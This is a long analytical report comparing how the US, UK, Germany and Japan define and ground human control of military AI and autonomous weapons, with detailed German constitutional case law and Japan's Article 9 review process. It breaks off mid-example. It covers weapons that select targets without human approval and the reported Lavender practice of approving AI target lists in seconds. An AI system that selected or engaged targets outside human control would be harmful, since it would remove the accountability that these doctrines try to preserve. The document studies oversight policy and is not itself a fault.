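# Human control of military AI in national doctrines and their constitutional foundations

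## What human control means and how a constitution can bear on it

Human control of military AI is the role people keep in decisions to use force when software can find targets, propose attacks or carry them out. Armed forces already use such software in drones, missile defences and the headquarters where staff draw up target lists. Most large military powers say that humans will stay in charge of it, but they mean quite different things by this. They also give different reasons in their doctrine, meaning their published policies, directives and official statements on how their forces may use AI. Some governments appeal to their constitutions or to the law of war, others mainly to what works in battle.

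### Weapons that choose targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This wording is close to that of the American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). No treaty contains a binding definition. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), by research staff of the German Bundestag, reports that most working definitions describe a machine that searches for, selects and engages targets while nobody steers or confirms each attack. The machine's sophistication does not matter. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition.

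A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. The best-known case is Lavender, which Israeli forces used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily on the system's target lists and that personnel approved recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected the magazine's figures as baseless. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, recounts the dispute and adds a scenario in which an ally's software recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides, but the commander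 neither produced nor reviewed the recommendation and cannot fully audit it.

Little separates decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat software as an autonomous weapon in its own right as soon as it can merge sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike without an operator. On that view, many decision-support systems would become weapons if a single approval step were removed.

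### One drone under three kinds of control

Suppose an army sends an Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, to look for armoured vehicles along a road. The drone can recognise and track targets by itself. Under the strictest form of human control, it finds a vehicle, alerts the operator and waits for a yes or no. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop", and the American directive classes a weapon used this way as semi-autonomous. Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive described this practice in a 2023 interview.

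Anduril has also marketed the same aircraft with an operator "on the loop". In this mode, the drone carries out the whole attack unless the operator, who is watching, calls it off. How much control this veto gives the operator depends on how much time and information they have to use it. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon operator-supervised and expects the operator to be able to halt it before it does unacceptable damage.

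In the loosest arrangement, the operator sets limits before launch (for example, a stretch of road, a forty-minute window and armoured vehicles only) and takes no further part. The human is then "out of the loop". Russia's V2U drone reportedly works this way when jamming has cut radio contact, and by some measures the Altius could too. A person still chooses the place, time and type of target, but does so before launch and for a class of objects rather than a particular vehicle on a screen.

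The hardware is the same in all three cases, so an outsider who inspected the drone could not tell which rule its owner follows. The category describes a policy for using the weapon, and that policy can change quickly.

The boundaries between the categories are also not firm. Under the American directive, an operator may approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then search the area for them one by one. If it may, approval has turned into advance limits without anyone deciding that it should.

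### Three formulas

Governments summarize these choices in short phrases. The European Union, Germany and France use the phrase "meaningful human control," which means that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force. A strict reading excludes the drone that flies only under limits set in advance, at least once it loses its radio link. But supporters of the phrase do not always read it strictly. Germany lets the required level of control depend on the weapon and the situation, as the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) explains, and France counts control that people exercise while programming a system and defining its mission. France would ban only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and may allow those it calls partially autonomous.

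The United States requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no fixed minimum. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment here covers how, when, where and why a commander uses the weapon, and it does not require manual control. So the drone whose only limits are set in advance is allowed in principle, even for attacks on people, if senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding. The directive still requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions.

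Britain's term for human control is "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and will not develop any, a promise the United States has not made. But it defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, so the promise depends on the government's view of what each context requires. A ship's defences that fire on incoming missiles without waiting for approval could count as having appropriate human involvement, while the same arrangement over a town might not. Britain also maintains that the involvement must amount to meaningful human control, which lets it claim the European standard while leaving open how much involvement is enough.

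The Cove compares the American and British wordings with NATO's and describes them as closely related rather than sharply distinct. That is a fair description of the law underlying them. But the wordings differ in effect when a commander is satisfied that a weapon's limits are tight enough and someone else objects. Only "meaningful human control", read strictly, then gives the objector grounds for refusing the weapon.

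### Five criteria for effective control

*Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs, 2021) found fairly broad agreement that humans must keep a decisive role in killing, but continuing uncertainty about how to put that principle into practice. Deutscher Bundestag staff took up this problem in a research paper finished on 6 November 2026, after a member of parliament asked when a person's part in the decision to attack amounts to control that is effective in fact and sufficient in law. They set out five criteria: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. The paper is not binding and does not represent the Bundestag's own view.

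For the drone over the road, understanding would mean that the operator knows what the software classifies as an armoured vehicle and where it tends to make mistakes. Predictability would mean that she can foresee how the drone will behave on that road in that weather. She would also need to see what it is doing and have a stop command that reaches it in time, because she may well be able to watch an attack that she can no longer prevent. Afterwards, it must be clear whether she or the superior who set the limits answers for the result.

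By these criteria, a human in the loop does not always have more control than one on or out of it, because a person's position in the loop determines when they act, not whether they know enough for the act to count. The commander with ninety seconds personally approves the strike but barely understands the recommendation. A crew that sets narrow limits for a well-tested interceptor may have more control, even though it approves no individual engagement.

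### What the law of war already demands

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds every state whatever its constitution. Its rule of distinction requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires steps to spare civilians before and during an attack. The Deutscher Bundestag staff write that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such. People can make some of the required assessments in advance, but others depend on the situation at the moment of attack. The staff see machines reaching their limits in those cases, while proponents of the weapons point to greater precision and fewer human errors.

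Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a weapons review, a legal check of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its directive also requires legal reviews. The duty is less settled for decision-support software. According to The Cove, lawyers disagree over whether a system needs a new review each time its maker retrains or replaces the underlying model.

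No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although states have discussed them at the UN since 2014. The general rules govern how forces carry out an attack. They leave each state to decide which of its organs may send forces into combat and to whom a commander answers at home. They also do not settle whether a person has a right not to be killed by a machine that selected them as a target, when the attack is otherwise lawful. A constitution can add rules on these points.

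### Four constitutional channels

A constitution can bear on human control most directly through a right that binds the state. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, opens with human dignity, and critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine that selects a person to kill treats that person as a mere object. A technology-assessment report from the Deutscher Bundestag's 2017–2021 term examines dignity separately from humanitarian law. This makes sense because a strike could respect distinction and proportionality and still violate dignity if the objection is to who or what chose the target. Critics must also show that the right protects enemy soldiers abroad. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June order on AI in national security, the passages on constitutional rights concern free speech, surveillance and the privacy of American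 citizens, and do not mention the people a weapon targets.

Constitutions also determine who may authorise force. The Bundestag must consent to armed deployments of the German forces, which is why the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the Bundeswehr as a parliamentary army. Such a rule affects individual attacks only indirectly, because parliaments vote on missions rather than targets. But a mandate means less if weapons select targets for long periods in ways that the members who voted for it could not have foreseen.

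Rules on command and responsibility bear more directly on the use of force. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes. Software is not an individual, so arguably it can never be a link in that chain. But the chain also stays whole when a commander sets the limits and answers for the outcome, even if nobody approves the attack itself. The argument from command therefore supports human responsibility more firmly than human approval. It is also relevant to the worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrongful harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Alliances complicate matters because an Australian officer may act on a recommendation from a partner's software, made to the partner's standard, but according to The Cove still answers to Australian law and the Australian people.

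Finally, a constitution may limit the purposes of the armed forces. The Basic Law provides for national and alliance defence, and Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war. Such limits need not make a state cautious about every use of autonomy. Defence against a salvo of missiles leaves the least time for human approval, so a state that confines its forces to defence could accept a good deal of autonomy in that role. The American directive makes a similar allowance without any such constitutional limit. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. A defensive exception alone is therefore poor evidence that a constitution has shaped a doctrine.

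### Constitution, statute or directive

How firmly a rule binds depends on the type of legal instrument that contains it. A ministry's directive is the easiest to change. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and whoever holds that office can, in cases of urgent military need, waive the senior review it requires. In June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. None of these steps required a vote in Congress, and the memorandum expressly creates no right enforceable in court.

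Only the legislature can enact or repeal a statute. So far Congress has passed laws about the directive without replacing it, and these laws require the Pentagon to report when it removes or waives a safeguard but do not prevent it from doing so. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days when it changes the directive's text, and must report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service. It must also disclose any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation.

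A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the standard of appropriate human judgment and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, which would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. These requirements cover most of the German criteria, though the bill keeps the American standard. If the bill became law, a president could no longer remove the requirements by memorandum alone.

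A constitution ranks above both statutes and directives and is usually the hardest of the three to amend. Where courts can review legislation, they may strike down a statute that conflicts with it. But constitutional texts are vague. They contain no provisions on drone swarms or confidence scores, so someone has to derive a rule from a general phrase, and others can dispute the derivation. The working detail remains in directives. A constitution's high rank also matters little where no court or parliament can make the executive comply with it. Britain, which has no single written constitution, can change even basic rules by an ordinary Act of Parliament.

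Every constitutional argument competes with the argument from strategic advantage, which holds that the degree of human control should depend on what wins or deters wars. Its proponents, including CSIS, point out that jamming cuts drones off from their operators, that a single drone strike can occupy three to six people, and that rivals are already fielding faster and more autonomous systems.

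## Human dignity and parliamentary control in Germany

Germany is a good test of whether a constitution can require human control of weapons. Article 1(1) of its Basic Law makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Under Article 1(3), the basic rights directly bind the legislature, the executive and the courts, and therefore the armed forces. Article 79(3) prohibits any amendment that would affect the principle of dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down statutes that violate it. Judges often assess violations of dignity using the object formula, coined by the lawyer Günter Dürig in the 1950s, under which the state may not treat a human being as a mere object. But the court has repeatedly played down how much the formula can settle, as Hans-Georg Dederer noted in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* (2018).

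### The Aviation Security Act judgment

In January 2003, less than two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's bank towers and threatened to crash into one. The Bundestag responded with an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3), in force from January 2005, let the air force shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it against human lives and nothing else would avert the danger. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could give the order. Several lawyers and an airline captain, who all flew often, complained to the Constitutional Court that the act allowed the state to kill them.

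On 15 February 2006 the court declared the provision void on two grounds. The first concerned federal powers. The judges then read the Basic Law as barring the armed forces from using military weapons in a domestic emergency of this kind, a reading the court relaxed in 2012. The second was the right to life, read together with human dignity. Passengers and crew in a hijacked aircraft are helpless. The court held that a state that kills them to save people on the ground uses their deaths as a means of rescue, and so denies them the value people have in their own right.

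The court rejected the arguments made in defence of the Act. It held that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, even if the passengers might have only minutes, and that boarding a plane does not mean consenting to be shot down. The judges also rejected the claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon, replying that this claim itself treated people as things.

The court reached a different result for an aircraft with only attackers on board. Attackers have chosen to attack, and a state that shoots back treats them as responsible subjects by holding them to the consequences of that choice. The court confined its reasoning to situations short of war. It left open whether citizens might owe a greater sacrifice when an attack aims to destroy the state and its legal order, and it did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime.

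### From the airliner to the enemy soldier

Suppose the Bundeswehr sends a drone to search a stretch of front and attack any enemy infantry it finds, without human approval. The 2006 reasoning could forbid this only if Article 1 protects foreign soldiers outside Germany, which it probably does. Dederer holds that the basic rights bind the Bundeswehr abroad, although in armed conflict they have to be read alongside humanitarian law. The Constitutional Court confirmed in a 2020 judgment on foreign surveillance that foreigners abroad can invoke basic rights against the German state. Dederer accepts that if killing by machine did violate dignity, the Bundeswehr would have to give up such weapons altogether, whatever other armies did.

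The court's reasoning is harder to apply to an enemy soldier, who resembles neither the passenger nor the hijacker. Unlike the helpless passenger, he is armed and part of the fight. But he may be a conscript who had no choice about fighting, and the drone attacks him because of his status as a combatant, whether or not he is threatening anyone at that moment. The court's argument about responsibility for one's own choices therefore does not fully apply to him. Humanitarian law still permits the attack. In Dederer's account, it allows combatants to be killed to weaken the enemy, without implying a moral judgment of the individuals who die.

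If selecting people by status were enough to make them mere objects, ordinary artillery would also violate the Basic Law, which Dederer considers impossible. Article 87a provides for armed forces for defence, and Article 24(2) lets Germany join systems of collective security and fight within them. He argues that the constitution must be read consistently, so its acceptance of war as regulated by humanitarian law has to influence what Article 1(1) means.

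Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur, wrote that "death by algorithm" degrades people to targets. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, holds that deliberate killing is permissible only after a human has made an informed decision that considers the particular lives at stake. In Germany, the political scientist Elvira Rosert and a co-author argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019) that opponents should base their case on dignity rather than on harm to civilians, since better technology might one day remove that danger. A volume from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung makes the same objection but limits it to life-and-death decisions outside self-defence.

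The 2006 judgment gives these writers some support. The court found a violation even though the passengers would have died in any case, so dignity is not a matter of counting deaths. A defender of autonomous weapons therefore cannot answer the objection merely by showing that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. But the judgment also poses a problem for these writers. Under the Aviation Security Act, a minister would have decided each case personally, with particular lives in view, and the court still found a violation because of what the state would have done to the passengers. The judgment therefore does not establish that a human decision is enough to protect dignity, or that a killing without one violates it.

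Dederer rejects the dignity argument outright and is convinced by the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's ethical case against it. He argues that if an attack is militarily necessary and uses lawful means, the law requires no further moral assessment of each death. He cannot see why being killed by a machine should be more terrible than being killed by a soldier. In his view, the critics are really objecting to the horror of war, which is a matter for the rules against starting wars rather than the rules for fighting them.

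On enemy combatants, his argument is the stronger one under current case law, though no German court has ruled on the point. His weakest step is to infer from the Basic Law's acceptance of war that it also accepts machine selection of targets. The Basic Law may accept war without accepting every method of waging it, and the two sides disagree about whether it accepts this one. The comparison with the airliner is closer for civilians killed incidentally, because they too are uninvolved. A year after the judgment, Andreas Zimmermann and Robin Geiß asked in the journal *Der Staat* how a killing that offends dignity in peace could respect it in war. Geiß (2019) cites that article in *Autonome Waffensysteme*. But if dignity forbade all such deaths, it would forbid nearly all modern warfare, including warfare that uses no software.

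A less dramatic constitutional argument may be more durable. Dederer points out that waging war is an exercise of executive power and that Article 20(3) binds the executive to law. Applying law means fitting a general rule to particular facts and being able to give reasons for the result, and he doubts that a machine can simply reproduce this process. The Israeli scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further and object that programming a weapon fixes in advance a decision that the law requires someone to weigh at the time. Dederer answers that an algorithm might count as a guideline like those that ministries may issue under German administrative law to steer how officials use their discretion.

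His conclusions are less permissive than his criticism of the dignity argument suggests. He argues that people must take part in the decision wherever the technology cannot meet the demands of humanitarian law. The same weapon might therefore operate with full autonomy where only military targets are present, but require a human decision elsewhere. It must also remain in the chain of command, which he takes to mean that a person can send it an order at almost any time. A drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its radio link would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

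### What the Bundestag votes on

The Basic Law also places the armed forces under parliamentary control. In its judgment of 12 July 1994, the Constitutional Court ruled on German participation in the Adriatic embargo, the surveillance flights over Bosnia and the UN mission in Somalia. It allowed such missions under Article 24(2) but required the Bundestag's consent, normally before the forces go into action. The judges derived this parliamentary reservation from the Basic Law's provisions on defence and from German constitutional tradition since 1918, as no single article contains it.

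The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 requires the government to submit a motion stating the mission, area, legal basis, duration, cost, required capabilities and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the motion but cannot change it, and it can later withdraw its consent. When danger is imminent, the government may act before seeking consent.

The Act applies when soldiers take part in armed operations or are expected to. Using a swarm of drones would almost certainly require a vote even with no soldiers nearby, because some soldier launches the swarm or sets its limits, and the Act does not distinguish between a soldier in Mali and one in Bavaria. The court has also read the requirement broadly. In 2008 it held that the government should have sought consent for German crews on AWACS surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war, reasoning that people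 who supply information for the use of weapons can be part of an armed operation without carrying weapons themselves. By that reasoning, German staff who run decision-support software for an ally's strikes could also need a mandate.

The constitutional requirement for parliamentary approval would probably still apply if contractors launched the drones, or if software launched them on a prearranged signal. The requirement covers the use of armed forces, and an ordinary statute cannot narrow it by mentioning soldiers. Besides protecting German lives, it guards against a risk the court has stressed, that a small operation will draw the country into a larger conflict. A machine can start such an escalation as well as a soldier can. In a 2015 ruling on an evacuation from Libya, the court refused to exempt operations merely because they were minor.

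The reservation does much less to control how autonomous weapons behave, and members of parliament learn very little from a ceiling on troop numbers about a mission in which one crew launches a hundred drones. The Bundestag could refuse its consent until the government wrote limits on target types or unsupervised searching into the mandate, but neither the 1994 judgment nor the Act requires such limits. In a war of national defence, parliament would not vote on each mission. Under Article 115a it would determine once, with the Bundesrat's consent, that the country is under attack, and that decision would cover the fighting for which the Bundeswehr is now equipping itself.

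Parliament has more leverage over purchases, because the ministry has long had to bring large contracts to the budget committee. The Social Democrats, then a partner in the governing coalition, used this in December 2020 to block weapons for the Heron TP, a remotely piloted drone, and the committee released the money only in April 2022. During that dispute the international lawyer Christian Marxsen told the Bundestag in *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme* that he saw no general legal ban on acquiring or using armed drones. He expressly left automatic weapons out of his assessment, so his statement does not settle the constitutional question for weapons that choose their own targets.

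### The soldier who can refuse

*Innere Führung*, usually translated as "leadership and civic education", is the Bundeswehr's principle that a soldier remains a citizen in uniform, bound by conscience and law as well as by orders. West Germany adopted it in the 1950s so that its new army would not repeat the obedience of the Wehrmacht. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes the values of the Basic Law, above all respect for human dignity, as the core of the principle. Section 11 of the Soldiers Act gives it legal force. Soldiers who ignore an order that violates human dignity do not commit disobedience, and no soldier may follow an order if doing so would be a crime.

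The freedom of conscience in Article 4 of the Basic Law can also protect a soldier who refuses to work on software. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a Bundeswehr IT project because he feared it would support the American-led war in Iraq. The Federal Administrative Court cleared him on that ground in 2005.

These rules depend on an order passing through someone who can refuse it. When an operator must approve each of a drone's attacks, the operator can refuse. If the drone receives only limits in advance, the last chance to refuse comes before launch, when nobody yet knows whom it will hit. If it then attacks a man who is trying to surrender, no soldier is present to recognise that the order has become unlawful. An engineer at the manufacturer, to whom section 11 does not apply, may have made the decisive choice.

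This is a serious reason to keep a soldier close to the decision, but the law does not require it. The right to refuse belongs to the soldier, so an enemy cannot demand that the Bundeswehr put someone who might refuse between the weapon and its target. Nor does the state violate a soldier's conscience by giving him no order. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's guideline for reconciling the principle with the technology is to have as much *Innere Führung* in AI as possible and as much AI in *Innere Führung* as necessary, which would give a programmer little help.

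### The Ramstein judgment

On 15 July 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled on Germany's duties toward people killed by an ally. Two Yemeni men had lost relatives in an American drone strike in 2012. The United States relays signals for such drones through its air base at Ramstein, and the men wanted the German government to ensure that this use complied with international law.

The complainants lost, but the court established a duty that could matter in later cases. It held that Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, including abroad. This mandate can become a duty to protect particular people if the danger to them has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating the international law that protects life. The complaint failed because the court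 did not find such a risk of systematic violations. The judges gave weight to the German government's assessment that the American criteria for choosing targets were legally tenable.

An ally that guided autonomous weapons through a German relay would presumably face the same test. The standard would be international law, and a victim could not win simply by showing that no person had chosen the target. Although the duty to protect comes from the Basic Law, humanitarian law supplies most of its content, much as Dederer proposes for Germany's own attacks. Even when German forces do the killing, the litigation over the 2009 Kunduz air strike suggests that having a legal right does not guarantee compensation.

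### The defence ministry's rules

Judges have thus left the government considerable discretion, and the defence ministry (BMVg) has used it. Its regulation K-9000/102, in force since 9 April 2026, covers AI in everything from personnel files to weapons. The head of the ministry's innovation and cyber department approved it, and a regulation of this kind needs no vote in the Bundestag. K-9000/102 stayed classified for four months, according to *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (Fersen 2026), a critical commentary for a peace-policy circle close to the Social Democrats.

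The public version of BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) names "our" standards of value and international law, humanitarian law in particular, as the normative foundation for military AI. The chapter on the legal framework covers the constitution in one general sentence, which says that the use of AI is subject to the same constitutional conditions as anything else the forces do. New weapons with AI components must go through the Article 36 review. The ministry cites the Paris Declaration of February 2025, a political statement by a group of governments, for the commitment to "context-appropriate" human judgment and control within a responsible chain of command.

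The Basic Law does influence the ministry's position indirectly. The ministry requires any use of AI to accord with *Innere Führung*, whose core is human dignity, and wants commanders trained to permit AI, to limit it and to answer for it. But the same chapter on ethics instructs staff to take account of "normative changes of preference" in times of crisis and conflict, and to adapt ethical principles where necessary. That instruction is hard to reconcile with the guarantee of dignity in Article 1(1), which no majority may amend. The drafters would probably have mentioned the article in this passage if they had thought it fixed a minimum of human control.

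The regulation's most important distinction is between human control and human interaction. People are to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires it. The amount of human involvement depends on the situation, and the ministry expects to need less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. This is close to the sliding scale that Dederer derived from humanitarian law in 2018. It also continues an earlier line of criticism, in which the Bundestag's technology-assessment report *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) found the phrase "human in the loop" far too crude to settle who is responsible for an attack.

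In September 2026, the journalist Till Eckert asked the ministry what the sentence meant, and *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026) reports the examples it gave. Once a person had released the system, a ship's defences could engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats on their own, and another system could autonomously lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. Suppressive fire is the harder case because it is aimed at places where people are, and it falls outside the American directive's exemption for defending ships and bases against objects. The ministry would not say which steps of an attack a human must always take.

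Eckert contrasts this with the government's position in 2020, when it told the Bundestag that decisions about lethal force, and responsibility for it, had to remain with people. The ministry's spokeswoman used almost the same words in 2026, but the decision may now come earlier. The ministry counts a commander's release of the ship's defences as a decision to use force, even if nobody chooses any target afterwards. The Bundeswehr (2026) still assures the public that people will keep making the important decisions, with AI in support.

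### The treaty position and the purchases

At the talks on the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states discuss autonomous weapons by consensus, Germany seeks to ban only fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. In April 2026 the government told the Bundestag that it distinguished these from weapons with automated functions and weapons with autonomous functions under human control, according to Fersen. Germany has supported a binding protocol since 2024. Germany and France regard human control as sufficient if people understand the system, validate its rules of engagement, carry out the legal review and set the mission's goal, target types, duration and area.

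Fersen objects that someone who sets such a frame decides about categories of people and never about the person the weapon finds. The official definition of a lethal autonomous weapon lends this dignity argument some support, since it covers only systems meant primarily to use lethal force against persons. But the weapon must also perceive, judge, decide, act rationally and learn without any human influence or control. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet all these conditions, and it is difficult to name one. Bundestag staff describe a broader approach at the Geneva talks, which would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, as well as unpredictable ones. If dignity were driving German policy, one would expect Berlin to adopt that rule, but its own version lets a weapon seek out people as long as someone has set the frame.

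Two researchers at the Bundeswehr University in Munich welcomed the end of "human in the loop" and judged the regulation up to date, while Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group, finds no clear limits in it. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, examines the question under both international and constitutional law. Writing on 17 November, he holds that states had failed either to ban fully autonomous weapons or to regulate military AI by convention, and that the concept of relevant human control still needs a more precise definition. He urges Germany to work hard for international regulation.

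The ministry's other reasons are strategic. In the regulation, BMVg warns that German troops may face opponents who give machines the authority to engage, and it calls more AI indispensable for keeping pace with them and offsetting its own personnel shortage. It instructs staff not to substantially restrict or delay the use of AI, and to add national requirements to NATO and EU standards only where legally or politically unavoidable. In the same month, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking officer signed the country's first military strategy. Its public part is BMVg's *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026).

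The Bundeswehr is buying loitering munitions, one-way drones that circle over an area until they find a target, and the government told the Bundestag that credible deterrence requires versions with AI support. Helsing, a German company that offers autonomous drones and aircraft, is already a supplier. The journalist Wilhelmine Stenglin reported at the time, in *KI im Militär*, that the decision to buy came while the forces still had no strategy for using AI.

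## Article 9 and the defence ministry's AI guidelines in Japan

Japan's constitution, in force since 1947, seems to forbid armed forces altogether, whereas Germany's Basic Law provides for them and binds them to basic rights. Article 9 renounces war as a sovereign right and the threat or use of force as a means of settling international disputes. It also bars Japan from maintaining land, sea or air forces or other "war potential". Japan nevertheless has a large, modern military, the Self-Defense Forces. *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), the white paper of Japan's Ministry of Defense, reports that defence spending passed nine trillion yen for the first time in the 2026 budget.

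### Minimum necessary force

The government has defended this arrangement since it founded the forces in 1954. That December, Seiichi Omura, the minister in charge of defence, told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that stopping an armed attack differs in kind from using force to settle a dispute. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal adviser, reproduces his answer in *憲法第9条と自衛権（自衛隊の合憲性）* (2021), a briefing on Article 9. Under this interpretation, Japan may keep the minimum force necessary for self-defence. The defence ministry calls the resulting posture exclusively defence-oriented. Its *Other Basic Policies* explains that Japan uses force only if attacked, uses no more than self-defence requires, and limits its capabilities to the same minimum.

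That minimum excludes few weapons outright. In *攻撃的兵器と防御的兵器*, a briefing on offensive and defensive weapons, the Bureau rules out those suited only to devastating another country's territory, such as intercontinental missiles and long-range bombers. Most other weapons can serve attack or defence, and Japan may own them if its forces as a whole stay within the minimum. The test depends on the destruction a weapon can cause, regardless of who or what selects its targets, so a short-range drone that chose its own targets would pass more easily than a crewed long-range bomber.

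Until 2014 the government held that Japan could use force only if Japan itself was attacked. Shinzo Abe's government changed this on 1 July 2014 without amending the constitution. Its *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (2014) also allowed force when an attack on a closely related country threatens Japan's survival and clearly endangers the Japanese people's basic rights, provided that there is no other appropriate means of repelling the attack and that force is kept to the minimum necessary. The Cabinet presented this as an application of the "basic logic" in a 1972 government paper, though that paper had concluded that Japan could not defend other countries. The Diet put the change into law in September 2015 after more than 200 hours of deliberation, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan's Security Policy* (2026). The Supreme Court has never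 decided whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so in practice the Cabinet has far more freedom to interpret Article 9 than a German government has to interpret the Basic Law.

The constitution also requires the prime minister and all other ministers to be civilians, a response to the military's hold on politics before 1945. The prime minister has supreme command, the defence minister supervises the forces, and the Diet approves defence operations. These rules put officers under the control of elected politicians but, like the Bundestag's votes on missions, do not specify how closely anyone must supervise a weapon.

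### How the ministry screens a project

The ministry published its first general policy on AI in July 2024 (防衛省, 2024). The policy lists seven priority uses, from detecting targets to office work, and states that AI only supports human judgment and that people must stay involved. On 6 June 2025 the ministry issued rules for developing weapons, the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Ministry of Defense, 2025). The guideline applies mainly to prototypes and defines AI as machine-learning software, so it does not cover a drone that follows hand-written rules or a finished weapon that Japan buys abroad.

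Officials first determine whether the AI's output affects any function that can destroy something. If it does not, the project counts as low risk, and the office running it checks its own work against a technical list at ordinary progress meetings. Software that predicts when engines will need repair would fall into this category. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because its output reaches the weapon only through a person, and the guidelines do not specify whether that counts as affecting the weapon.

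All other projects need a legal and policy review before they start. The reviewers, who include legal experts, check that the planned weapon can comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, as well as other international and domestic law. They must also confirm that it is not an autonomous lethal weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The formal definition describes a weapon that both lacks appropriate human judgment and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command, so a weapon with only one of these faults might fall outside it. The reviewers' checklist is stricter and requires the design to provide for both human judgment and operation within a responsible chain of command.

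If the reviewers reject the project, the ministry cancels it. If they approve it, the project counts as high risk and goes to a technical review by the ministry's own AI specialists, who can consult outsiders. The specialists return to the project at milestones such as design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation. They check whether operators can intervene at the right moment, understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. They also examine bias, record-keeping, reliability, safety mechanisms and compliance with law. The guidelines don't call for cancelling a project that fails the technical review, so the project office would presumably have to fix the fault and try again.

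The Japan Times identified two weaknesses when the guidelines appeared: ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and they depend on companies to disclose data that may be commercially sensitive. The ministry also has an interest in approving projects, since one stated purpose of the guidelines is to promote the use of AI in defence equipment.

### A coastal drone under review

Suppose the ministry wants a drone that takes off from one of Japan's southwestern islands, patrols a strait and dives onto landing craft. Its software recognises vessels and guides the attack, so the project cannot count as low risk.

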